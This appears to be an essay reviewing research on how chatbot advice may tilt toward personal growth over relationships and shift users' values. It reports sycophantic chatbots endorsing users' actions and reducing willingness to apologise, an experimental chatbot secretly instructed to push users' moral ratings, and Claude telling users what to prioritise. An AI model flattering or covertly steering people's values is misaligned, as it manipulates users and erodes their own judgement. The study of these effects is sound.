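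Additive advice does not always serve growth; "ring your sister every Sunday" is additive too. But a week has a fixed number of hours, so someone who keeps adding things will eventually have less time for what she already does. The accountant's chatbot gave additive advice when it suggested planning regular visits to her partner. It treated a choice between two lives as a scheduling problem and did not mention what she would have to give up.

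Advice like this can still be good by most measures, so asking whether people like it won't reveal the leaning. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and asked teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice to compare the top-voted comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing who wrote them. The raters preferred the models' replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But they judged qualities such as effectiveness, warmth and clarity, not which goods a reply favoured. Everyone who posts on that forum also already wants to become more disciplined, so a reply full of new routines would suit them.

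Fiction also shows what models treat as a normal life when they aren't made to choose between fixed options. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B write 594 short stories about everyday matters such as career growth, debt and making friends. When the prompt gave no age, the main character was usually a younger adult and hardly ever middle-aged. Younger characters explored opportunities and formed new relationships, while older ones tended to face loss, keep to familiar routines and get help from the young. The stories often treated older characters' achievements as remarkable for their age.

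If that is right, models may treat growth as a good mainly for the young. A retired teacher who asked about moving to a new city might get quite different advice than the accountant would. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers had no human-written stories to compare with the models', and their prompts asked for a story "for an older adult", which could also mean a story that an older reader would enjoy.

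### What models expect to satisfy people

Researchers can also describe a real person to a model and ask it to estimate how satisfied that person is with life. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) did this for 64,000 people in 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. Estimates from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on the survey's ten-point scale. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of training on other respondents' answers.

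People who feel free to run their own lives report much higher satisfaction, but all four models gave this too little weight. They also underestimated how much satisfaction rises with income. Every model except Claude predicted that satisfaction rises steeply with education, although education adds little once one knows a person's income, marital status and work. The models also gave too much weight to whether someone considers democracy important, and overestimated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction.

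The researchers suspect that the models rely on how people write about life. Public discussion often treats education as a mark of success, so a model may link it to satisfaction more strongly than the survey data do. To test this kind of mechanism, they gave the models invented research linking satisfaction to absurd things, such as hearing unicorn voices at one extreme and having a dinosaur companion at the other, and then asked about phrases whose meanings lay between the two. The estimates from GPT, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly from one extreme to the other, while Claude's changed much less. This shows that models can extend an association to similarly worded cases, but not that they came to link education with satisfaction in that way.

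Newer models still make people look more alike than they are. For *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), Powdthavee repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six models and 93,901 people in 66 countries. Within an income group, people's satisfaction had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' standard deviations ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they understated the spread by 24% to 60%.

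Even so, the models largely got right where satisfaction varies most. It varies more among poorer people than among richer people, and all six models' estimates showed the same pattern. A model can understate the spread and still get this pattern right. For example, if the real standard deviation were 3 points among the poor and 2 among the rich, a model that gave 1.5 and 1 would halve both figures but preserve the ratio between them.

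This compression is probably mostly a feature of prediction, not evidence that the models' values include a narrow view of how lives can turn out. Powdthavee told the models to give the answer each person would most likely give, and best guesses always vary less than the things they are guesses about. A forecaster who gives the most likely temperature for each day will predict fewer extremes than occur. Ordinary regressions also understated the spread in the same data. The compression would matter for advice if a chatbot assumed that the user had the most likely reaction, because some people are miserable in excellent jobs and the accountant could be one of them.

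### Cultural skew

Models' failure to capture differences between countries is harder to excuse, because good predictions about individuals should still produce roughly correct national averages. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared life satisfaction across countries, adjusting for income, health, education and work. Actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly fell within half a point of the US level, even though the models were given each person's country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are considerably more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models placed these countries near or below the United States.

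The models also applied nearly the same relationship between income and satisfaction everywhere, although extra income goes with a larger rise in satisfaction in less developed countries. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries where fewer people use the internet, as one would expect if the models had learned mainly from text written in rich countries. This correlation doesn't prove that the text is responsible, but the researchers found that adding information from underrepresented places improved the estimates substantially without closing the gap.

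Models can also be wrong about which kinds of people are happy. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (2025) reports that conscientious, outgoing and open people were happier in the human data. Among the respondents a model simulated, open and agreeable people were happier, and outgoing people were less happy. Such a model might underestimate how much a sociable person would gain from staying near her friends.

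The developer's country does not seem to predict how strongly a model favours growth over connection. DeepSeek's gap between the two was 0.16, between GPT-4o's 0.13 and Gemini's 0.20, although many people would expect a Chinese model to give more weight to family and other close ties. Unlike the other two, DeepSeek clearly favoured achievement over security. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and all of them have newer successors.

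The company that made a model does not seem to predict the picture it favours either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words such as "love" and "friends". Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, also made by Google, had the lowest winning rate for connection of the three models Chen and colleagues tested. These results do not contradict each other, because Gemma and Gemini are different models and scoring single words is very different from choosing between two futures. They do suggest that a model's family and the words it scores highly are not reliable guides to how it will advise people.

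### Choosing as an American would

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4's choices between lives were close to those of Americans, which suggests that its idea of the good life is not peculiar. They used 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs about a person's work, family, friends, hobbies and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. They showed the stories in pairs to 2,907 Americans and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

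Two Americans who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two-thirds of the time, so its choice predicted what someone would pick better than another person's choice did. Noise in people's answers helps explain this. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, about a quarter of them switched. After adjusting for this noise, the researchers estimated that on average 80% of people truly prefer the same story in a pair, and that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's favourite in 86% to 92% of pairs.

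They also calculated how much extra income each story was worth to people and to the model. The two sets of valuations matched closely, and when GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, the differences in value between stories were about as large for the model as for people. The stories often involved marriage, friendship and community work, so a strong bias against connection should have weakened the match. But a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed, because 28 stories are too few to separate the value of a marriage from that of the job or town that came with it.

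The difference was clearer for length of life. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it gave longevity about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, and when it reasoned first, it gave longevity more than twice as much weight as people did. Only the second difference was large enough to rule out chance.

These results are in some tension with the claim that models have a distinctive leaning, but they do not refute it. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to choose as a human would, so they measured how well it predicts what Americans want. Chen and colleagues told their models to assess the situation and choose, without asking them to play a role. A model's predictions can differ from its own choices, just as a careers adviser may know that most clients would rather stay near their families and still recommend the distant job. The match with Americans is also consistent with the evidence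 of cultural skew, since everyone in the study lived in the United States.

The more worrying possibility for Chen and colleagues is that people would favour growth too. If Americans who read the same Reddit dilemmas chose growth over connection at similar rates, the models would have picked up a human preference without strengthening it. The leaning could still do harm, because a chatbot could spread an American preference to people who don't share it, but it would need a different explanation. I think this remains a real possibility until someone runs the comparison.

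A model that perfectly matched the majority would still advise some people poorly, since on average a fifth of people truly prefer the other story. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their attitudes to work, money, risk and hardship. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions. So if the accountant told a chatbot that she cares little for money, it might still pick the life a typical American would want.

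### Which theory of well-being the pattern fits

The preference for growth over connection most resembles an objective list theory that ranks self-development highly. It also resembles Aristotle's idea that a good life develops and exercises a person's abilities. But Aristotle thought nobody would choose to live without friends, so a ranking with connection at the bottom would fit his view poorly.

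Chen and colleagues' method could not have identified a hedonist model, because none of the four value groups is about pleasure. A hedonist might choose the London job because interesting work is enjoyable, and GPT-4o would probably have labelled that choice "growth".

A desire theory could explain the results even if the models have no leaning towards growth. Someone who asks strangers whether to leave a small town may already want to go, and a model that noticed this and picked leaving would be satisfying her desire. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues accept that some people who post dilemmas may want confirmation of a choice they have already made, though they note that the main forum they studied forbids such posts. GPT-5.4's match with American choices would also fit a desire theory, but the researchers had asked it to choose as people do, so the match doesn't show which theory its advice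 would follow.

A model can estimate how someone would answer a life-satisfaction survey without treating that answer as the measure of a good life, so these estimates do not show that models hold any theory of well-being. There are also hints that what models recommend can differ from what they predict will satisfy people. The models in Chen and colleagues' study favoured options that offered autonomy and novelty, whereas those in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study underestimated how much satisfaction depends on feeling free. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks.

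A model's predictions about satisfaction and its advice could still affect each other. If a chatbot recommends whatever it predicts will make the user happiest, errors in its predictions become errors in its advice. It might advise someone to return to university because it overestimates how much education improves people's lives. A researcher could test for this by giving one model descriptions of the same real people in separate conversations, asking in one where each person would be more satisfied and in the other what each should do. None of these studies did that. The accountant might get different answers if she asks where she would be happier and whether to take the job.

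## How a conversation can move a person's values

Suppose the accountant spends half an hour one evening discussing the London job with a chatbot. She might follow its advice and take the job. She might change her verdict on a single case, for example by deciding that a colleague who left his girlfriend behind for a job in Dubai did nothing wrong. She might have a value shift, where promotion matters more to her that evening but her priorities then return to what they were. Or she might have a value change, where she comes to rank achievement above the people she loves and still does two years later, when she has to decide whether to care for her father.

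Of these four effects, only a change in her values would by itself alter her idea of the good life. She could take the job without such a change. She could also excuse her colleague without one, since she may only have learned that his girlfriend had urged him to go. The distinction matters because researchers know much more about how people follow advice and change their verdicts than about how their values change, and some describe a changed verdict as a changed value.

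### Following advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults chosen to represent the UK population. Most of them spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people reported that they had followed its advice.

In a control group that talked to the chatbot about hobbies instead, 59.5% also reported following its advice. The gap of 16 points may understate the chatbot's influence on personal matters, since trying a new hobby is usually easier than confronting a manager. It may also overstate that influence, because nobody checked what participants had done, and people might feel they ought to report progress on a serious problem.

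High stakes did not seem to deter people from following the chatbot's advice. They reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, as judged by an automated grader that rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. They followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice (64.8% against 73.0%). They were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot did more than approve plans they already had.

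Luettgau and colleagues found that advice about personal problems did not lastingly improve people's well-being, which they measured by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related matters into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who follow advice are those who were ready to change something. A single twenty-minute conversation is also a small intervention, and three weeks is too short to learn whether a new job was a good idea.

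The researchers did not measure participants' values, so the trial cannot show whether those moved too. Repeated use might also have more effect than one conversation. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants' willingness to take its advice rose a little with each session. Two of the three groups had a chatbot set up to tailor its replies to them, using either summaries of earlier conversations or answers to a survey. At first, these groups were less willing to take its advice than the group with an ordinary chatbot. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can feel presumptuous if it seems to know someone too soon.

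### Changing a verdict on one case

Moral dilemmas are a simple way to test whether a chatbot can change someone's judgement. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. The 1,269 American participants first read an answer that recommended either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some answers included an argument, and others gave only the recommendation. The researchers attributed each answer to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", although ChatGPT had written them all.

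| Advice | Judged pushing right after advice in favour | Judged pushing right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, and neither the argument nor the supposed adviser changed it by a statistically reliable amount. Krügel and colleagues infer that people find dilemmas burdensome and accept almost any advice that relieves them of the burden. If that is right, the participants took the advice because it answered a hard question, not because they had come to value lives differently. Bad arguments may still put people off. *Tailored to you* cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted badly justified moral advice.

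ChatGPT wrote the answers used in the experiment in December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that later versions recognise the dilemma and decline to take sides. The experiment is therefore evidence about people's susceptibility, not about what a current chatbot would tell them. Few people will ever face the bridge dilemma, and someone may give up a verdict on an invented case more easily than one about her own family.

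Changes in moral judgment can last at least a couple of weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

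The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up, though that last average comes from only 26 participants. Ratings of the acts participants had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they probably hadn't noticed that one was meant to persuade them.

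The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, so drift could explain some of the change. The average rating stayed steady in the neutral conversations, but these covered acts with high and low ratings together, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, and the drift would have to be large to account for a rise from 3.2 to 4.7.

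The title still claims more than the experiment showed. Participants rated the same acts each time, so a lower rating for the manager could mean that they remembered a good argument about that manager. If they had come to care less about fairness in general, they should also have judged new cases of favouritism more leniently, but the researchers did not test new cases. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts also changed only inconsistently, which one would not expect if their values had changed deeply.

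A chatbot can also change how people judge their own quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

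The study compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what participants had done, not with a neutral one. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues explain that neutral replies would not have solved this, because readers often took them as approval.

Someone who leaves such a conversation feeling vindicated may value the friendship as much as before and only think that her friend should apologise first. But the flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and the reply to the accountant similarly left out her partner's. If such omissions can affect how people judge a quarrel, they might also affect which goods seem important to them, even when the chatbot neither flatters nor recommends anything.

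### A shift in priorities that fades

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this possibility with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice to the person who had posted it, and filled in part of a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values. One dilemma, close to the accountant's, was whether to accept a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay where the writer and a partner prefer to live. In another, a teenager with a sports scholarship has a stepfather who wants him to study law. In the third, a young man who does most of the caring for a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away. Everyone saw all three, in different orders.

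Only the second round differed between the groups. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 people to each model. The researchers named no values in the models' instructions and told each model to act as a thinking partner for participants, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it". Each conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, and participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words in the same window but could not reply to it. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the third round, so the researchers could see whether any effect lasted into the next task.

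Their main measure was a personal-focus score. It sets openness to change and self-enhancement, which both concern a person's own interests, against conservation and self-transcendence, which concern relations with other people. In each round participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how much each one resembled them, from 1 to 6. If OC, SE, CO and ST are the average ratings for openness, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, then

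personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

The multipliers are the number of descriptions in each group. Two of the 19 descriptions fall between groups and are left out of the score. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group averages 4.4 on openness, 3.7 on self-enhancement, 4.0 on conservation and 4.8 on self-transcendence. The first two, the personal values, average 4.1 and the last two, the social values, average 4.4, so the score is −0.3. If self-enhancement alone rises to 4.4, the personal average also becomes 4.4 and the score rises to zero. The group now gives relatively more weight to personal values, although its concern for others has not changed.

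The real participants shifted in a similar way. All four groups began on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47, and the three chatbot groups moved to the personal side after their conversations. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These rises equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. Earlier experiments designed to change people's values had effects of roughly the same size.

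By the next task, the difference from the control group had shrunk to close to zero, between −0.06 and +0.08. About two-thirds of the drop came from the chatbot groups moving back towards where they started. The rest came from the control group, whose focus on personal values rose slowly throughout the session. People who had talked to a chatbot therefore ended slightly more focused on personal values than they began, but no more so than people who had only read a text.

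Participants moved in the same direction without their value rankings becoming more alike. This is possible because the differences between people stay the same if everyone's score rises by, say, 0.4. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's profile of values was from their group's average and detected no convergence in which values people favoured. By the third round, however, people who had used a chatbot varied less than the control group in how strongly they favoured some values over others. The advice they wrote did not converge, although each person's advice echoed words and ideas from their own conversation.

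A shift that lasts ten minutes could still matter if the person makes an important decision in that time. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which the values active at the moment of choice predicted the choice best. The accountant might email her acceptance to London while the conversation is still open. However, the researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift affected even the advice they wrote minutes before the questionnaire.

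The experiment also does not show what caused the shift. Participants with a chatbot spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on the second round, compared with 9.1 minutes in the control group, and they had to type their thoughts instead of only reading. The chatbots could also bring up new considerations, unlike the fixed text. The shift might have come from longer thought, more effort, new ideas or the models' particular emphasis. Talking to a thoughtful friend for as long might have had the same effect. A comparison with human conversation partners would help identify the cause, as would a control group that spent the extra minutes writing notes.

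Participants' concern for others stayed about the same after the conversation, changing by between −0.01 and −0.20 points on the six-point scale, so the results also don't show that the chatbots made people less caring. Self-transcendence appeared to fall only after the researchers subtracted each person's average rating, a standard step that turns ratings into priorities. Participants rated most things higher after the conversation, so a rating that stayed about the same fell relative to the rest. The subtraction doesn't affect the personal-focus score, because it lowers both halves of the formula equally. That score rose mainly because people identified more with descriptions of ambition and success.

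### Whether people moved the way models lean

Rahman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the direction of the shift is that the models already lean that way. They point to many studies in which commercial models express values typical of Western, educated and rich populations that tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This explanation may also seem to fit the finding by Chen and colleagues that models favour growth over connection when forced to choose.

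The two results match only roughly. The growth that models favoured falls mostly under Schwartz's openness to change, whereas the participants' shift came mainly from self-enhancement. Two people may both move to London, one to find out what she is capable of and the other for a job title, with different ideas of a good life.

The models' priorities and the shift in people's values match better when values are grouped only as personal or social. Growth and achievement are both on the personal side of the circle, and the models' preference for growth over achievement was too small to be reliable. People's values shifted in a direction roughly halfway between self-enhancement and an even blend of self-enhancement and openness. So both models and people favoured personal values over social ones, but they differed in which personal values they favoured most. They also differed on social values,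 with models giving connection the lowest priority and people's concern for others barely changing.

Even a perfect match would not show that the models' leaning caused the shift, because Rahman and colleagues did not measure how much attention the models gave to each value in these conversations. All three dilemmas set someone's own plans against the needs or wishes of people close to them. Discussing a stranger's career for a few minutes might bring ambition to mind whatever the model's leaning. There is also no sign that a stronger leaning produced a stronger shift. Gemini had the lowest winning rate for connection in the forced choices, yet people who talked to it shifted the least. That comparison is weak, because the two studies used different versions of the models and the differences between the three shifts could be chance.

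A better test would randomly assign people to one of two thinking partners with opposite leanings. If both groups moved towards self-enhancement, the cause would be something about the conversation itself, and retraining the model to say more about love might not prevent the shift.

### Looking for lasting change

Psychologists generally find that a person's overall ranking of values changes slowly, over years, though deliberate effort can speed this up. Rahman and colleagues cite a thirty-minute exercise, designed by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv to strengthen benevolence, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. That exercise had participants persuade themselves to care about others, whereas a chatbot conversation about a job offer isn't designed to change anyone's values. Still, because a single session can affect values for weeks, a lasting effect from chatbots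 is plausible. Nobody yet knows whether small shifts add up when someone has such conversations every day, or whether people get used to them.

The five-day experiment in *Tailored to you* comes closest to everyday use. The researchers did not report any measure of value priorities, but they did ask about norms. Afterwards, participants found it more acceptable than before to seek advice, care and friendship from a chatbot and to tell it intimate things. In two of the three groups, participants also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand.

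These answers suggest a kind of change that a ranking of values would not show. Someone could rank friendship as high as ever but come to think that a chatbot can provide it. Her conception of the good life would then have changed, because she would have a different view of what friendship is. The evidence for this is preliminary. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so we don't know how the answers would have changed without one. The researchers also asked about norms right after the fifth session and did not check whether the changes lasted.

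Another approach is to look for changed values in past conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from a week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for value judgment distortion, which occurs when an interaction leads someone to make judgments that are not true to her own values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit her job who begins to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment she actually cares about.

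Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's own values are, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. They counted it as present when users let Claude make their moral judgements or tell them what they value. In a moderate case, a user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong, and in a severe case, the user systematically defers to Claude's moral judgement. Anthropic estimates that the severe form occurs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and the mild form in about 1 in 70. At that rate, a service handling a hundred million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily.

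In typical cases, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative", or told the user what to prioritise in a relationship. Users usually asked for these verdicts and seldom pushed back. They also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general. Training a model on such ratings might therefore encourage the pattern.

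Among the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues detected no actual instance of value judgment distortion. They found that users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to regret something they had done in 0.018%. But their method could hardly have found a changed value, because it depended on the user recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, for example by writing that she should have trusted her instincts. Someone whose values had changed would judge the conversation by her new values, so she would probably see nothing to regret and might well be grateful for it.

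Even a better classifier could not fill the other gaps in a single transcript. The transcript does not show what the user valued a month earlier, so a woman who writes that her career comes first may be reporting a new priority or a lifelong one. It does not show what she would have concluded if she had talked to her sister instead. It also ends before she makes the later choices that would distinguish a change in values from a passing mood. To observe a change, researchers would need to measure the same people's values repeatedly over months, and to show that chatbots caused it, they would need to randomly assign people to different amounts or kinds of chatbot use.

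The measure also covers only cases where users give up their own judgement. It does not cover how a chatbot could influence values through the goods its replies dwell on. Sharma and colleagues rate a conversation as having no potential for distortion when the AI helps a user clarify her values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. Rahman and colleagues instructed the thinking partners in their experiment to do almost exactly this, and people's priorities still shifted.

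## From many conversations to a shared idea of the good life

A society's idea of the good life depends partly on what its members value, but it also includes the words they share for praising and criticising lives, what they expect of one another, the institutions that make some lives easier than others, and the measures that governments and employers use to judge how people are doing. If conversations with chatbots led everyone in Leeds to rank achievement a little higher, and the change lasted, the city would not necessarily have a new idea of the good life.

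Two cities could differ in all these ways even if their residents gave identical answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. In one, people might call an accountant who turns down a promotion to stay with her partner "devoted", and her firm might offer it again a year later. In the other, people might say she "settled", and her firm might never offer it again. The average resident would value love equally in both cities, but acting on that value would do much more harm to the accountant's reputation and career in the second.

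Practices can even move in the opposite direction from opinions. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, give the example of farm animals. By 2015, more than 62% of Americans thought animals should have some protection or rights, and nearly a third thought they should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Either a poll or a visit to a factory farm, taken alone, would give a misleading picture of how these societies regard animals.

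Shared words matter because people use them to judge their own desires. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) draws here on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Jürgen Habermas. Taylor used the term "strong evaluation" for the way people judge their desires as noble or base, admirable or contemptible. The accountant may want the London job and also wonder whether wanting it is ambitious or just vain, and she did not invent either word. Habermas similarly held that nobody owns the language in which people interpret their needs, so nobody can revise a community's values alone. If the accountant decides that "settled" ought to be a compliment, little will change until other people start using it that way.

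### How technologies change moral views

In his theory of technological mediation, Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it, including when they make moral decisions. An ultrasound scan in pregnancy, one of his examples, presents the foetus as a separate being and, by measuring the fold at the back of its neck, as a possible patient. Parents who see the result may face a decision they would not otherwise have had. The scan doesn't settle what they should do, and people with different views about abortion may draw different conclusions from the same image.

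Research on technomoral change, by Tsjalling Swierstra and others, looks at how technology and morality change each other. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) builds on a list of mechanisms compiled by John Danaher and Henrik Sætra. There are six, and a chatbot could plausibly work through any of them:

| What the technology changes | An older example | What a chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
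| The options people have | Ventilators can keep a body alive after the brain has stopped functioning | Offer advice on anything at any hour |
| What a choice costs | Contraception makes sex less risky | Let people ask for help without owing a favour |
| Which relationships are possible | Phones connect people who live far apart | Serve as a confidant that is not a person |
| What people in a relationship expect | Email creates pressure to reply promptly | Lead friends to say "have you asked the chatbot?" |
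| Who has power | Car buyers can compare prices online | Give a few companies influence over advice |
| How people see a situation | Ultrasound presents the foetus as a patient | Present a partner as an obstacle to a plan |

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* adds that a technology's moral effects depend on the concepts people use to understand it. For example, people worked out the moral implications of "brain death" as they decided how to use new medical technology such as ventilators. A chatbot could influence concepts more directly than a ventilator because it produces language.

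None of this implies that the new moral views are better, or that the technology alone produced them. Hopster and colleagues reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its culture and norms. They think a technology might only enable a change that people already wanted, or trigger one that other causes had prepared.

### The pill as a test case

The contraceptive pill is a good case for checking such claims because economists have tested what it caused. Before the 1960s, Western sexual morality tied sex closely to marriage and reproduction, and demanded chastity especially of women. The pill, available from the early 1960s, gave women reliable control over their fertility. Between then and the mid-1990s, the number of people using contraception worldwide rose from around 30 million to about 900 million. The share of Americans who considered premarital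 sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s.

The pill could have contributed by making sex before marriage less risky, which removed one practical reason for avoiding it. As more people had sex before marriage, it became harder to treat as shameful. Separating sex from reproduction also weakened arguments that sex was legitimate only if it could produce children, including arguments against homosexuality.

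But there are other explanations. Young people's sexual norms had already changed radically in the 1920s, and later decades also brought growing individualism and more women in paid work. Values also helped to bring about the pill. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and her organisation helped to pay for the research that led to it.

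*The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) examined the pill's effect on women's careers and marriage. Just after 1970, the share of American women graduates entering professional programmes rose substantially, and the age at which women graduates first married began to rise sharply. Because many other things changed around 1970, Goldin and Katz also compared states with different laws on young single women's access to the pill. If the pill delayed marriage, women should have married later in states where they could get the pill sooner. They concluded that the pill had made it easier for women to undertake long professional training.

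The economist Caitlin Myers revisited the question and got different results in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, which revised the coding of the state laws and took fuller account of other policies, including those on abortion. It found that access to the pill had little if any effect on the chances of marrying or giving birth young, while access to abortion had a substantial effect. The later version of the study, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers, 2017), still suggests from trends in sexual behaviour that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, but credits abortion with letting large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood.

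So the pill probably helped to change sexual behaviour and norms, but something else seems to explain much of the change in when people married. Anyone who relied on dates alone would have credited the pill with both changes. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots, and harder to correct, because they reached most places at about the same time. If surveys in 2030 find that people care more about careers than they did in 2020, that alone will be very weak evidence that chatbots caused the change.

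### Shared words

Language is the most obvious route from individual conversations to a shared idea of the good life. Monti warns of "linguistic value capture", adapting an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In Nguyen's account, value capture happens when someone with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that presents an explicit, usually simplified version of one of them, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, someone might take up walking for her health and end up caring mostly about her daily step count.

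Monti thinks chatbots could capture people's values without simplifying them, because they adapt their wording to each user. Suppose a chatbot describes the London job as "investing in yourself" and staying in Leeds as "putting your life on hold". The accountant might start to weigh the decision in those terms and use them again when her sister faces a similar choice.

Friends and parents also use loaded phrases but, according to Monti, people who talk to each other can both reconsider their words. If the accountant tells her mother that "on hold" is unfair, her mother may stop saying it to anyone. A chatbot might apologise and drop the phrase for the rest of the conversation, then use it with the next person. The company could change that, but the accountant has little influence over it.

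Monti accepts that models' values are often erratic and depend heavily on context, as the questionnaire studies also suggested. That makes it less likely that models are teaching everyone a single ideal. Monti is more worried that developers and other powerful institutions can steer the language that models use, and that ordinary users can't challenge this in the conversation. Monti makes a philosophical argument about this risk but doesn't measure how far anyone's vocabulary or values have changed.

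A related argument, which borrows from Nietzsche, starts from the idea that people have no fixed self and form one partly by contesting the ideals others offer them. Text from a model is hard to contest because readers may not know that a model wrote it, cannot find out why it favours a particular ideal, and rarely change the model by objecting. Because models learn from existing text, they may also keep repeating old ideals until people stop having the arguments that would normally revise a society's values.

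The argument is less convincing for current chatbots than it was for earlier models. Companies replace their models often, and a user can argue with a chatbot for as long as she likes. But her objection affects the next model only if the company trains on it, so she still has less influence over a chatbot than over a friend.

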